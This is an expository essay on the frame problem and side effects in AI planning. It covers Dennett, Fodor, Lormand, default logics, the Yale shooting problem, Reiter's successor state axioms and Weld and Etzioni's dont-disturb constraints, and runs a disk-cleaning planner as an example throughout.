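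Dennett also had doubts about stored expectations. He discussed programs that interpret events using stereotyped situations, which Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. These programs do well as long as the world fits the stereotypes. When it doesn't, they cannot recover, and a designer has to add something for the new case. Dennett described each addition as a bet on what patterns future events will follow. The same objection applies to concerns, because KIP's store covered only the accidents that Luria and his colleagues had experienced or thought of.

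In Dennett's story, the side effect that R1 overlooks also defeats its goal, because the battery is no safer in the corridor if the bomb is there too. The disk-cleaning program fully achieves its goal even though it deletes a colleague's log. A robot that considered every consequence relevant to its goal would have saved the battery, but a disk-cleaning program with the same ability would still delete the log.

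### Fodor's claim and Dreyfus's regress

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the most general objection to a filter to Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1983 that anything could be relevant to working out what an action will change, so nobody can rule out a property of the situation in advance. Lormand (1991), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, illustrates the point with Dennett's wagon. The number of times the wheels turn matters if their squeaking sets off the bomb, and the colour of the walls could matter if someone has painted the room to camouflage the door. Lormand goes on to argue that the problem is manageable.

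The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of the cup's position, and of the spoon's position too if a spoon was resting in the cup. It could go through its entire database after every movement, but that would take too long if it knew as many facts as a person does. If it checks only some of them, it needs a way to tell when it has checked enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". KIP stops when it has gone through its stored concerns, but whether it has checked enough by then depends on what Luria chose to store.

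Fast retrieval doesn't solve this. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But that doesn't explain how a program could work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

An obvious response is to make relevance depend on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that it can now reach the shelf under the cup if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write down which facts are relevant in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, objected that this leads to "a regress of contexts", because the robot can recognise a context only by picking out relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a broader context.

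A rule that lets a planner delete files nobody has opened for a year can lead to the same regress. The rule may work on a student's laptop, but on a machine that holds backups, people depend on files they never open. So the planner first has to recognise what kind of machine it is working on, and it needs signs for that too.

A designer can still hope that the regress ends. In KIP it ended quickly because the only context was a person asking about UNIX. Wilensky and colleagues had chosen UNIX partly to limit how much of the world the program had to cover.

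### Leaving unchanged facts alone

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Drew McDermott protested that the philosophers' new questions had no connection with the original frame problem, according to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998). John McCarthy took a similar view in his notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He wanted to reserve the name "frame problem" for the technical problem and agreed with McDermott that formal reasoning with defaults had essentially solved it. He liked McDermott's term "the prediction problem" for the broader problem of expressing what follows from actions and events.

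Lormand supports the distinction with a program whose only task is to report the effects of events in as much detail as it can. Every effect is relevant to that task, so the program has none to ignore, but it still needs a way to infer that the wagon has kept its colour. The technical frame problem can therefore arise without the relevance problem.

Most AI programs kept track of changes with some version of what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, a name Lormand credits to the philosopher John Haugeland. As under the STRIPS convention, the program changes only the records that an action affects. In one version Lormand describes, the program records that the bomb is on the wagon from time 1 onward, and that single record covers every later moment. If someone takes the bomb off at time 100, the program gives the record an end time. It never has to consider the colour of the walls.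 This would have prevented R1D1's proof about the walls, but not the one about the wheels, because the wheels do turn.

Fodor's question remains, because the robot still cannot determine whether it has updated everything that changed. If it doesn't update its record of the spoon, that record may now be wrong.

The strategy has a more basic limitation for prohibitions because it governs only the planner's records and doesn't restrict what the planner does to the things they describe. The disk-cleaning program can delete server.log and still describe the disk accurately. Even a full solution to McCarthy's prediction problem would only let the planner predict what will happen, not determine which changes are forbidden.

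### People also overlook things

McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, even when they have all the information they need. The encyclopedia gives the example of novice chess players. If rationality has to allow for limited time and computing power, a program shouldn't have to foresee everything either. Fodor replied that this permits a limit on what the program considers but doesn't determine where the limit should be.

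Dennett too emphasised how much people miss, as when they plan how to move a piano and then meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggested that people seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they check their progress as they go. Both habits are sensible for a planner too, but Dennett added that one also has to recognise an impending problem as a problem.

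A system administrator might also delete server.log by mistake. When the colleague complains, the administrator, who already knew that people need their files, will understand what went wrong. Limited time to reason can excuse the administrator's mistake, but the disk-cleaning program would delete the file even with unlimited time, because it overlooked nothing in its description.

### Lormand's search from both ends

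Lormand argued that two standard AI techniques let a robot identify relevant consequences. One is bidirectional search. Dennett's robots reason only forward from the plan, and so produce consequences more or less at random. Lormand has the robot reason backward from the goal as well. The battery is safe only if it is far from the bomb, so their positions are relevant. The robot then considers only consequences of pulling the wagon that affect the positions of batteries and bombs. It finds the rule that things on a wagon move with it, concludes that the bomb will come along, and looks for another plan.

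The other technique, heuristic search, deals with the many circumstances that could upset such a rule. Haugeland had pointed out that a bomb might not move with the wagon if somebody had tied it to the doorknob. Lormand's robot would assume that nobody had, because this is unlikely, and consider the possibility only if its first attempts failed. Lormand proposed ranking rules by how reliable, how likely to apply and how generally useful they are. He added that the robot could check more of the circumstances explicitly when the stakes are high.

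This is a good answer to Dennett's story, but in the disk example the same method would discard the information that matters. The planner reasons backward from the goal and finds that usage must fall below 90, and that deleting or compressing files lowers it. It therefore considers only how each action affects usage. Whether a colleague's program is writing to a file does not affect how much space the file takes up, so the search ignores it. The planner can still delete server.log even though the filter works as intended.

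Lormand allows for goals besides the one at hand. His robot might always have the goal of staying out of danger, and on learning of a bomb it might form the goal of removing any "valuables" nearby. A planner with a similar goal could reason backward from the safety of valuable files and would discover the threat to server.log if that file counted as valuable. Lormand does not explain how the robot identifies valuables. He also says that the sleeping dog strategy reduces the number of updates "given a fixed set of needs". Somebody has to supply those needs before the reasoning starts, just as somebody had to supply the likes and dislikes of Wilensky's planner and the interests of KIP.

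Lormand's general reply to demands for content of this sort is to separate how a program should store and process information from what information it needs. AI research deals with the first, and specialists in each subject can help with the second. Somebody has to find out how often wagons malfunction and how often people put bombs on them, just as somebody has to find out what shape wagons are, but Lormand sees nothing deep in this.

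Lormand is right about much of what a planner needs. A designer can arrange to record ordinary facts, such as whether a program has server.log open. But whether it would be acceptable to lose the log depends on what the colleague wants it for, and statistics about log files can at best suggest a likely answer. The colleague could answer in a sentence, though the answer might be different next month.

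McCarthy's notes suggest how a planner might use such a sentence. Dennett had complained that programs built on stereotypes must wait for a designer to improve them. McCarthy distinguished redesigning a robot from telling it relevant facts, which a person can do without understanding much about how it works. For example, the UNIX Consultant's printing advice normally included filling a certain printer with paper, because the paper often ran out. The program left out that step if someone had entered the fact that the printer was full. Someone could similarly tell the disk-cleaning program to leave server.log alone, but the person who wants the disk cleaned may not know that a colleague is using the file.

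## Defaults, 1980 to 1991: why what solved the technical problem does not settle what is permitted

STRIPS copies every unlisted fact into the next state, and programs that use the sleeping dog strategy leave the records of such facts alone. Logicians wanted to express the presumption that things stay as they are in a logic, so that a program could conclude that a box had stayed where it was and people could check whether the conclusion was justified. By 1991 they had several ways of doing this. The presumption does not settle what a planner is permitted to change, though it might seem to offer designers a shorter list of prohibitions because "things stay as they are" sounds much like "leave things as they are".

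### Conclusions a program can take back

In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion. Whatever follows from ten premises also follows from those ten and an eleventh, a property logicians call monotonicity. Much everyday reasoning lacks this property. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of someone who typically meets an advisor on Thursday afternoons. Next Thursday may be an exception, so nothing proves there will be a meeting, but most Thursdays are typical, so it is reasonable to expect one without a sign to the contrary. Anyone who then learns that the advisor will be out of town all week drops that conclusion.

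A logic that allows this is called non-monotonic. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed one in which a designer can write default rules, and he used a single rule for the frame problem. Under that rule, a reasoner concludes that a fact true now will still be true after an action if it is consistent to suppose so. Lifschitz reports in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that this rule remained untested and suspect for years.

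*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) describes a different method, circumscription. The reasoner jumps to the conclusion that the only objects of a given kind are those it knows of and those it knows how to generate. In the rowboat example, the program assumes that the only obstacles to crossing the river are those it has been told about or can derive. McCarthy stressed that the results are conjectures and can even introduce contradictions. He also suspected that the frame problem was a special case of the qualification problem, so one method might solve both.

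To use circumscription on the frame problem, McCarthy introduced the notion of an abnormal change. In Hanks and McDermott's notation, the central axiom is

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) ⊃ T(f, RESULT(e, s)).

If fact f is true in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to event e in s, then f is still true after e. "Abnormal" has a narrow meaning here. Being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep only because going to sleep ends it. The designer writes down the abnormalities that events are known to cause, and circumscription adds the assumption that there are no more than the axioms require.

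More exactly, logicians compare models, which are complete descriptions of possible situations that satisfy all the axioms. A model is minimal if no other model lacks any of its abnormalities without having new ones. Circumscription supports a conclusion only if that conclusion is true in every minimal model.

This works well for a single event. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (VAL, 1985), an abstract signed with a computer login name, describes six blocks, three on a table and three on the floor. Someone puts the fourth block on the table. In the only minimal model, that block has moved and the other five have not, though nobody wrote frame axioms for them. But the abstract also reports that once blocks can stand on one another and the logic covers different situations, minimizing abnormality in one situation can conflict with minimizing it in another, and some minimal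 models are unintended.

### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, reduced the trouble to a story about a gun and a person, now called the Yale shooting problem. It needs four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the first situation.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
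4. Facts that are not abnormal with respect to an event persist through it, as in the formula above.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. Nothing of interest happens during the wait, so no axiom makes any fact abnormal with respect to waiting. The axioms have two minimal models, so the expected conclusion that the person dies does not follow.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
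|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended model | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality. Axiom 2 guarantees that the gun is loaded before the wait. If it is still loaded at the shot, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it isn't, then by axiom 4 something abnormal happened during the wait. Each model in the table has a different one of these abnormalities and no others, so neither model's set contains the other's, and both are minimal. Circumscription therefore supports only what is true in both models, which is that the person is alive up to the shot and may or may not be alive after it.

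Hanks and McDermott explain the two models by the order in which one makes assumptions. Someone who works forward assumes that the gun stays loaded during the wait, and deduces that the shot kills. Someone who works backward assumes that the person survives the shot, and deduces that the gun became unloaded during the wait. The axioms allow either order. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a logic McDermott had helped develop, so the problem was not limited to circumscription.

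Having several answers is not always a defect. In another of their examples, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically not, and Richard Nixon was both. The two defaults conflict, and it is hard to see what a logic should do other than allow both answers. The gun example has only one default, and everyone who hears the story knows which outcome is meant. McCarthy largely agreed. In a message to them, *temporal reasoning and default logic* (1986), he wrote that circumscription did just what it should in the Nixon case, but that in other cases the current version "doesn't do what we want".

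Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets would not help and could make matters worse. Suppose a fifth axiom also makes shooting a loaded gun abnormal with respect to whether the person is standing. The intended model now has two abnormalities, while the other model still has one. A program that preferred the smaller number would conclude that the gun had become unloaded on its own.

Researchers proposed several ways to select the intended model. Yoav Shoham preferred models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which favours the death over the unloading. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to let designers minimise earlier abnormalities first. According to Lormand, others defended the same choice by arguing that the shot gives some reason to expect a death, while nothing in the description suggests that the gun will unload.

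Preferring late changes isn't always right either. Hanks and McDermott mention that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, add a case where someone looks at the gun after the wait and finds it unloaded. The program then has to reason backward to what must have happened, but one repair of default logic was designed to prevent backward reasoning. Vo and Foo also discuss a 1989 repair of circumscription that handles the shooting correctly but needs extra axioms about which situations exist. They conclude that a designer has to fit the method to each domain.

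Hanks and McDermott had hoped for a general method that would deliver the right conclusions from simple axioms. Instead, people had to decide which conclusions were right, find a criterion that selected them, and write it into the logic. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", they wrote, and it needs a separate justification. "As little change as possible" permits two answers even for this story of three events, though it had seemed to be such a criterion. A planner that looks for the least disruptive plan can face similar ties, such as the one between the three disk plans that each changed two facts.

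### One axiom for each fact

In 1991 Reiter published a solution in classical logic, building on work by Edwin Pednault, Lenhart Schubert and Andrew Haas. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain it with the fact that an object is broken. Three kinds of action can change this fact. A robot breaks a fragile object by dropping it, a bomb breaks any object it explodes next to, and a robot that repairs an object makes it whole again. If these are the only ways in which the fact can change, a single successor state axiom covers every action. When action a is possible in situation s,

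Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡
(∃r. a = drop(r, x) ∧ Fragile(x, s))
∨ (∃b. a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s))
∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬∃r. a = repair(r, x)).

Here do(a, s) is the situation after the action, ≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or" and ∃r means "for some r". So object x is broken after the action in exactly three cases: a robot dropped x while x was fragile, a bomb exploded next to x, or x was already broken and nobody repaired it. If the action is opening a door, the first two lines are false and the last part of the third is true, so x is broken afterwards if and only if it was broken before. The program can derive this without a separate frame axiom, and it can do the same for every other action that the formula doesn't mention.

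The disk needs only short axioms. For the existence of a file, it is enough to write

exists(f, do(a, s)) ≡ exists(f, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(f).

A file is compressed after an action if the action compressed it, or if it was already compressed and the action did not delete it. It is on tape if the action copied it there or if it was on tape before. Because f can be any file, these three axioms cover nine of the ten facts. The tenth, low, follows from the others by a definition of disk usage. The three axioms and the definition replace the 72 frame axioms and the separate statements of the 18 effects.

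With M actions and N facts, the designer writes N successor state axioms instead of almost MN frame axioms. With a thousand of each, that is a thousand axioms instead of nearly a million, though each action still needs its own precondition axiom. In the box world, one axiom would cover all 48 pairs that the vase added.

The Yale story also has only one outcome in this form. The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it or if it was loaded before. The person is alive after an action if they were alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. Waiting appears in neither axiom, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. By assuming that the list of causes is complete, the designer has ruled out the other account, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

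Lormand calls axioms of this kind "hugely and implausibly bold" because they assume that one knows every possible cause of an effect. Vo and Foo call this assumption domain omniscience, and point out that the solutions in classical logic also assume that actions always succeed, which leaves out the qualification problem. Bacchus and colleagues add that the simple version excludes constraints between facts, because such constraints can cause effects that nobody listed. The definition of low avoids this problem only because no action changes low directly.

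Using fewer axioms also doesn't necessarily reduce the reasoning a program has to do. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same, which successor state axioms solve, from the problem of inferring it. If a program takes twenty actions, it may still have to derive after each one that a box has not moved, much as Green's planner did.

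Reiter's earlier default rule also came back into use. Lifschitz credits this to logic programming and to satisfiability solvers, programs that search for truth values that make a set of formulas true. In *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz, 2012), he traces the rule to a line of code from 2001 in the RCS/USA Advisor program. Under that line, a wire keeps its signal value from one moment to the next unless the program can derive that it does not.

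### Two presumptions about permission

A designer who wants to control side effects can copy the form of these defaults by stating a general presumption and listing only the exceptions. The presumption can be either that the planner may change anything not on the list or that it may change only what is on the list.

In the disk example, both lists are short. If everything is permitted by default, the designer needs four prohibitions, against deleting or compressing either thesis.tex or server.log. The planner can then free enough space only by deleting old.tar. If everything is forbidden by default, exempting low and exists(old.tar) has the same result. But if the next task is to compress thesis.tex, the designer has to remove a prohibition from the first list or add an exemption to the second.

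If changes are permitted by default, a missing prohibition may let the planner delete something that somebody needed, and people find out afterwards. If they are forbidden by default, a missing exemption leaves the planner without a plan, which it can report before it has touched anything. This is a good reason to forbid by default wherever an unfinished task does less harm than losing a file. The reason is weaker if the disk is about to fill up and stop a hospital's records system, because leaving the disk alone would also do harm. Either default determines what happens in the cases nobody thought of, but the designer still has to supply the list of exceptions.

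*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) presents a planning language, K, that uses both presumptions. An action is available only if the designer has written an "executable" statement that covers it, but a state is acceptable unless a "forbidden" statement excludes it. The designer can also block an action in certain conditions with a "nonexecutable" statement, which overrides any conflicting "executable" statement.

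In K, the designer uses a separate statement to declare particular kinds of fact inertial. If the designer declares the existence of files inertial, the planner will predict that server.log survives every action not known to remove it. The planner can still delete the log, because only a "forbidden" or "nonexecutable" statement could stop it.

K does not distinguish what cannot happen from what should not happen. Eiter and colleagues use "forbidden" to exclude physically impossible starting states in which a block has nothing under it. A designer could use the same word to exclude states in which a file is on neither disk nor tape. The planner discards both kinds of state in the same way, and only the designer knows which are impossible and which are merely unwelcome.

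Logics for defaults can also handle exceptions to exceptions. Buccafurri, Faber and Leone, in *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance*, arrange rules from general to specific and let the more specific rule override the more general one. The designer can add a rule that penguins don't fly without rewriting the rule that birds do. For the disk, a general rule could protect every file that has no tape copy, a more specific one could permit the deletion of files left by crashed programs, and a third could protect those files while somebody is investigating the crash. The program can work out which of these rules applies to a given file, but somebody has to have written all three. The designer can also mark a rule as strict, so that nothing overrides it, but a strict tape rule would also protect a virus that had no tape copy.

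### Predicting a change and permitting it

People find errors in the inertia default by looking at the world. Suppose the tape is full, and copying thesis.tex to it overwrites the copy of old.tar. The designer didn't know this, so the planner predicts that old.tar is still on tape. Reading the tape shows that it isn't, and the designer can add the missing effect to the description of copying. The correction will be right for every later task on that machine, whether cleaning the disk or sending files to an auditor.

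When the planner deletes server.log, by contrast, all its predictions come true, and no better description of the actions could have prevented the loss. Imagine two disks that agree on all ten facts and on the effects of all nine actions. The colleague depends on server.log on the first disk, but on the second has given up the project and forgotten to stop the program. Deleting the log does harm only on the first. The same successor state axioms are true of both disks, so no conclusion drawn from them can distinguish the harmful deletion from the harmless one.

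People's wants are part of the world too, so the designer can add a fact, needed(f), that is true of the log on the first disk and false of the one on the second, and check it by asking the colleague. The planner can then correctly predict that a needed file will be gone, but the designer still has to add a rule that forbids such outcomes. The designer also has to decide whether the rule holds when the only alternative is to lose the thesis.

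Inertia is also a poor guide to needed(f), because the colleague can stop needing the log, or start needing another one, without any action on the disk. Classical planning assumes that only the planner's actions change anything, so a file that somebody needs today stays needed until one of those actions changes that.

The Yale story shows the same gap. Researchers worked for years to develop logics that correctly implied the person's death. In the intended model, the death counts as abnormal only because it is a change. Bringing the person back to life would be abnormal in the same sense. Circumscription compares different accounts of what happens after one fixed sequence of events. To save the person, a planner would have to compare different sequences, such as shooting and not shooting, and have a reason to prefer one. If its only goal were that someone fires the gun, a planner with Reiter's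 axioms would correctly predict the death and go ahead with the shooting.

### Fridgeons and the choice of vocabulary

Even as a prediction, "most things stay the same" is true only in a suitable vocabulary. Fodor illustrated this with the fridgeon, which he defined as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. A program that stores a record for every fridgeon has to update billions of records whenever Fodor turns the refrigerator on or off, so leaving unchanged facts alone saves it almost no work. Fodor concluded that solving the frame problem required a rule to keep such concepts out of the program's database. He thought that this would take a rigorous account of how people ordinarily sort the world into kinds, and that the problem was therefore "too important to leave to the hackers".

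Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the frame problem, replies that fridgeons are easy to represent with one definition, that something is a fridgeon if it is a particle and the refrigerator is on. When someone turns the refrigerator off, the program updates one fact, and everything about fridgeons follows. The fact low works the same way on the disk. Shanahan takes Fodor's real question to be the metaphysical one of what justifies choosing one set of objects and properties over another.

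Lormand proposes a practical rule that doesn't require an answer. The program keeps defined concepts in a dictionary and stores only facts in basic terms. If someone tells it that a neutron called Nancy is a fridgeon, it records that Nancy is a particle and that Fodor's refrigerator is on. Lormand makes an exception for defined concepts the program uses so often that it needs them at hand, such as "vegetable crisper". A program that constantly needed facts about individual fridgeons would have to store and update them all, but he says the concept would then no longer be odd for that program.

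The choice of basic terms can still affect predictions. McCarthy observed in 1977 that a state can be described in different coordinate systems, and that what it means to change one coordinate depends on the system. A note filed with VAL's abstract gives the example of a ball that rolls along a circular track and reaches its end. If the ball is described as moving in a circle, inertia suggests that it will keep circling, but if it is described by its direction and speed, inertia suggests a straight line. Experiments confirm the straight line, so they can show that one vocabulary suits the inertia default better than another.

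Two vocabularies can support the same predictions but lead to different prohibitions. Suppose the designer defines recoverable(f) to mean that file f is on the disk or on tape. This changes no prediction, because it only names a combination of facts the planner already had. But protecting exists(thesis.tex) forbids the planner to move the thesis to tape, while protecting recoverable(thesis.tex) allows it. The second rule is enough for an author who only wants the thesis to survive, but an author who has to submit it tonight needs the first.

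## A planner with protected conditions, 1994

By 1994, some planners had been protecting facts for nearly two decades, but only those that later steps of their own plans needed. Weld and Etzioni extended this mechanism to conditions that matter to people, whether or not the plan depends on them. Their paper's title, *The First Law of Robotics*, refers to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot may not injure a human being and must disobey any order that would make it do so. As a start, they proposed dont-disturb constraints, which take priority over the planner's goal, and restore constraints, which rank below it.

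### Threats to the plan's own steps

Suppose the disk-cleaning program has two goals, to have thesis.tex on tape and to bring usage under 90. It can copy the thesis and then delete it, but not in the opposite order, because it can only copy a file that exists. Many planners choose their steps before ordering them, so they need a way to notice such conflicts.

Austin Tate's 1977 planner NONLIN recorded what are now called causal links. A causal link consists of a fact, the step that makes it true and the step that needs it. In the example, exists(thesis.tex) is true from the start and the copying step needs it, so the planner records a link from the starting state to that step. When the planner adds the deletion, it checks the deletion's effects against the link. The deletion would make exists(thesis.tex) false, and nothing yet prevents it from coming before the copy. Planning researchers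 call such a step a threat. The planner can remove a threat by placing the threatening step before the step that makes the fact true or after the step that needs it. Nothing can come before the starting state, so the deletion has to follow the copy.

After the copy, no step needs the thesis to be on the disk, so the planner stops protecting it. If the only goal is to bring usage under 90, the plan has no copying step and therefore no link protecting the thesis, so the planner may delete the author's only copy straight away. The planner doesn't protect server.log in either case, since no step depends on it.

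### The dont-disturb constraint

Weld and Etzioni wanted the planner to protect certain conditions throughout the plan. The designer writes such a condition as a logical sentence, C. Their tape rule reads

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

where f can be any file. The protected condition is that f is on tape or still exists as a file on the disk.

The definition compares every later state with the starting state. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the plan's j-th action. Let θ be a substitution, which replaces variables such as f with particular objects. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n,

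if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. So every instance of C that is true at the start must be true after each action. If a plan leaves the order of some steps open, every order it allows must meet this condition.

The planner therefore does not have to correct violations that already exist. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a constraint protects the privacy of files belonging to a user called Gore, but one of them, `.plan`, is already readable by others. The agent must not make any more of Gore's files readable, but it can leave `.plan` as it is. For the same reason, the tape rule does not stop an agent from deleting a scratch file that it created during the plan. That file was neither on the disk nor on tape at the start, so its instance of C was false.

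### Testing an action before adding it

Whenever the planner considers adding an action to achieve a subgoal, it first compares each of the action's effects, E, with each constraint, C. The function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If C is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the result is "Q is false". A result of "true" means the effect certainly breaks the constraint, and "false" means there is no conflict.

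Weld and Etzioni apply this to a file called paper.tex that has no tape copy. To free disk space, the planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, after which paper.tex would no longer be a file. The function returns the condition under which the command breaks the rule, ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that the paper is not on tape. Unless the function returns "false", the planner has to make one of four repairs.

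| Repair | When it is possible | What the planner does | In the case of paper.tex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | adds the action as it is | impossible, because the file existed at the start |
| Confront | the effect occurs only if some condition S is true | adds the action, with a new subgoal that S be false when it takes place | impossible, because `rm` removes the file in any case |
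| Evade | something else can keep the constraint true | adds the action, with a new subgoal that secures this | copies the paper to tape first |
| Refuse | always | leaves the action out and looks for another | finds the space elsewhere |

Confrontation would suit the wagon in Dennett's story, because pulling the wagon moves the bomb only if the bomb is on it. A planner with a constraint against moving the bomb could plan to lift the bomb off before taking the wagon, provided it could do this without breaking the constraint.

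To evade the problem with paper.tex, the planner works out what must be true before the deletion for the paper to be on tape afterwards. Deleting a file from the disk does not affect the tape, so the copy must already exist. The planner therefore adds a copying step. Because that step needs paper.tex to be on the disk, ordinary threat detection puts the deletion after it. Reordering alone would not have been enough, because a dont-disturb constraint covers the whole plan, whereas a causal link covers only part of it and the planner can move a step outside that part.

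If the tape drive is broken and no other file can go, the planner has to refuse the order, as Weld and Etzioni intended.

The test takes little computation. Once the designer has put the constraint into a standard form, each call takes time O(ec), where e is the number of basic statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. Checking `rm`, which has one effect, against the tape rule, which has two statements, takes about two comparisons. Checking a deletion against two hundred rules of the same length would take about four hundred. The planner doesn't have to go through every file on the disk, as R1D1 would have done.

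The constraints' effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer possibilities to explore, which may speed up planning. But confrontation and evasion can add subgoals, and if the constraints rule out the short plans, the planner may have to search much deeper or may never stop. The test may also reject a safe plan when the planner has decided to delete a file but has not yet chosen which, though it will not accept an unsafe one. Weld and Etzioni believed that avoiding these mistaken rejections would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

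### Why the constraints never contradict one another

Several people may add rules to the same planner, and a later rule may conflict with an earlier one. If one rule requires a door to be open throughout the plan and another requires it to be closed, no plan can satisfy both. Weld and Etzioni point out that when rules require conditions to hold over a period, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of them is consistent.

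Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because the constraints only forbid the planner to make true instances of a condition false, and an agent that stays in the starting state makes nothing false. A rule that protects open doors is therefore compatible with one that protects closed doors, and together they require the agent to leave every door as it found it.

Weld and Etzioni write such a pair as a single constraint, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of P. This works only if the planner treats the two halves separately, so that the first keeps true instances of P true and the second keeps false instances false. Under the formal definition, the whole conjunction would forbid nothing, because P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is a contradiction and has no instance that is true at the start to protect.

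If P(x) is "file x exists", this constraint prevents the agent from deleting any file or creating a new one. If a designer writes one such constraint for every kind of fact, the agent can't change anything, so no plan can complete an unfinished task. The constraints are guaranteed to be consistent with one another, but they can still conflict with a goal.

### One rule for many files

The tape rule seems to answer the complaint that lists of prohibitions grow too long. Its two conditions protect every file on the disk, and the designer does not have to add anything when someone saves a new one.

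This saves work in the same way that successor state axioms do in describing actions, but somebody still has to choose the conditions. The tape rule protects the existence of a file with a given name, which is not quite what its author cares about. The rule would let the planner free space by emptying paper.tex without a tape copy, because a file with that name would still exist. But it would require a tape copy before the planner could rename the file to draft.tex, because no file called paper.tex would be left on the disk. A rule about contents would be closer to the purpose, but the planner would then need facts about contents, and the designer would have to decide whether an author may lose yesterday's version of a paper.

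Exceptions also have to go into the rule. Suppose the designer wants the planner to be able to delete temporary files that have no tape copy, and changes the constraint to

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) ∨ temporary(f)).

When the planner considers deleting paper.tex, the test shows that this breaks the constraint if the paper is neither on tape nor temporary. The planner can evade the problem by making either condition true. It can copy the paper to tape before deleting it. If it has an action for marking files as temporary, it can instead mark the paper and then delete it, which obeys the constraint but destroys the only copy.

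The designer can close this gap with a second rule, dont-disturb(¬temporary(f)), which stops the planner from marking a file as temporary if it was not temporary at the start. Because constraints override the goal, the planner then cannot mark old downloads as temporary even when a user asks it to. Each rule covers any number of files, but the designer still had to foresee how the exception would interact with the planner's actions.

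### What the planner has to know

A plan is guaranteed to obey its constraints only under the assumptions of classical planning, which include complete and correct knowledge of the starting state. If the planner's records wrongly show a copy of paper.tex on tape, the test will not prevent the file's deletion.

The planner also needs a complete description of what its actions do. Weld and Etzioni's method excludes general rules that derive one fact from others, so each action's description has to include every fact the action changes. If a robot moves block A from block B to block C, the description has to include that B is now clear, even though this follows from nothing being on B. In the disk task, a designer would have to specify when each deletion or compression makes `low` true. If a description omits an effect, the violation test doesn't check it, so even a constraint that protects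 the right condition won't prevent that effect.

Finally, the planner must be the only thing that changes the world. If a colleague reuses the tape after the planner has copied the paper onto it but before the planner deletes the original, the deletion can still cause the loss that the rule was meant to prevent. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important question they left open was how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

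Weld and Etzioni also considered having an agent protect people from harm it did not cause, as the second half of Asimov's First Law requires. The designer could add a name to each constraint to specify whose actions it covers: the agent's own, those of a user called Sam, or everyone's. Computers already did something similar when they asked users to confirm deleting all their files. But an agent that does not know what Sam is trying to do may work against him, and they expected users to find such supervision extremely annoying. An agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

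### Utility functions as an alternative

A dont-disturb constraint either permits a plan or excludes it. Weld and Etzioni considered a more flexible approach, in which the designer gives the planner a utility function that ranks states of the world from worse to better. They decided against it mainly because of the computation. A planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and obeys them, whereas a planner with a utility function has to look for the best plan and may need to examine every one. (They set aside another approach, in which the agent proves in a general logic of time that each action is harmless, because it too would take too much computation.)

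Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their constraints can express less than a utility function. The tape rule forbids the planner to delete a worthless file without a copy, even if a full disk would otherwise stop a hospital's records system. With a utility function, the planner could weigh one loss against the other. Constraints also handle amounts poorly. Weld and Etzioni remarked that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and that the question is how many. They suggested marking valuable resources so that the agent would use as few as possible, but it might again have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the fewest.

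Someone still has to choose the values in a utility function. Suppose the designer of the disk-cleaning program awards 100 points if usage is under 90, and deducts 1 point for each deleted file that is on tape and 50 for each that is not. This sensibly makes losing the thesis much worse than losing old.tar. But every outcome in which usage is under 90 and no file has been deleted gets the highest score, 100. The shortest way to reach one is to compress server.log, which may crash the colleague's program. The designer had not thought about compression, so the function deducts nothing for it. Leaving an effect out of a utility function permits it, just as leaving it off a list of prohibitions does.

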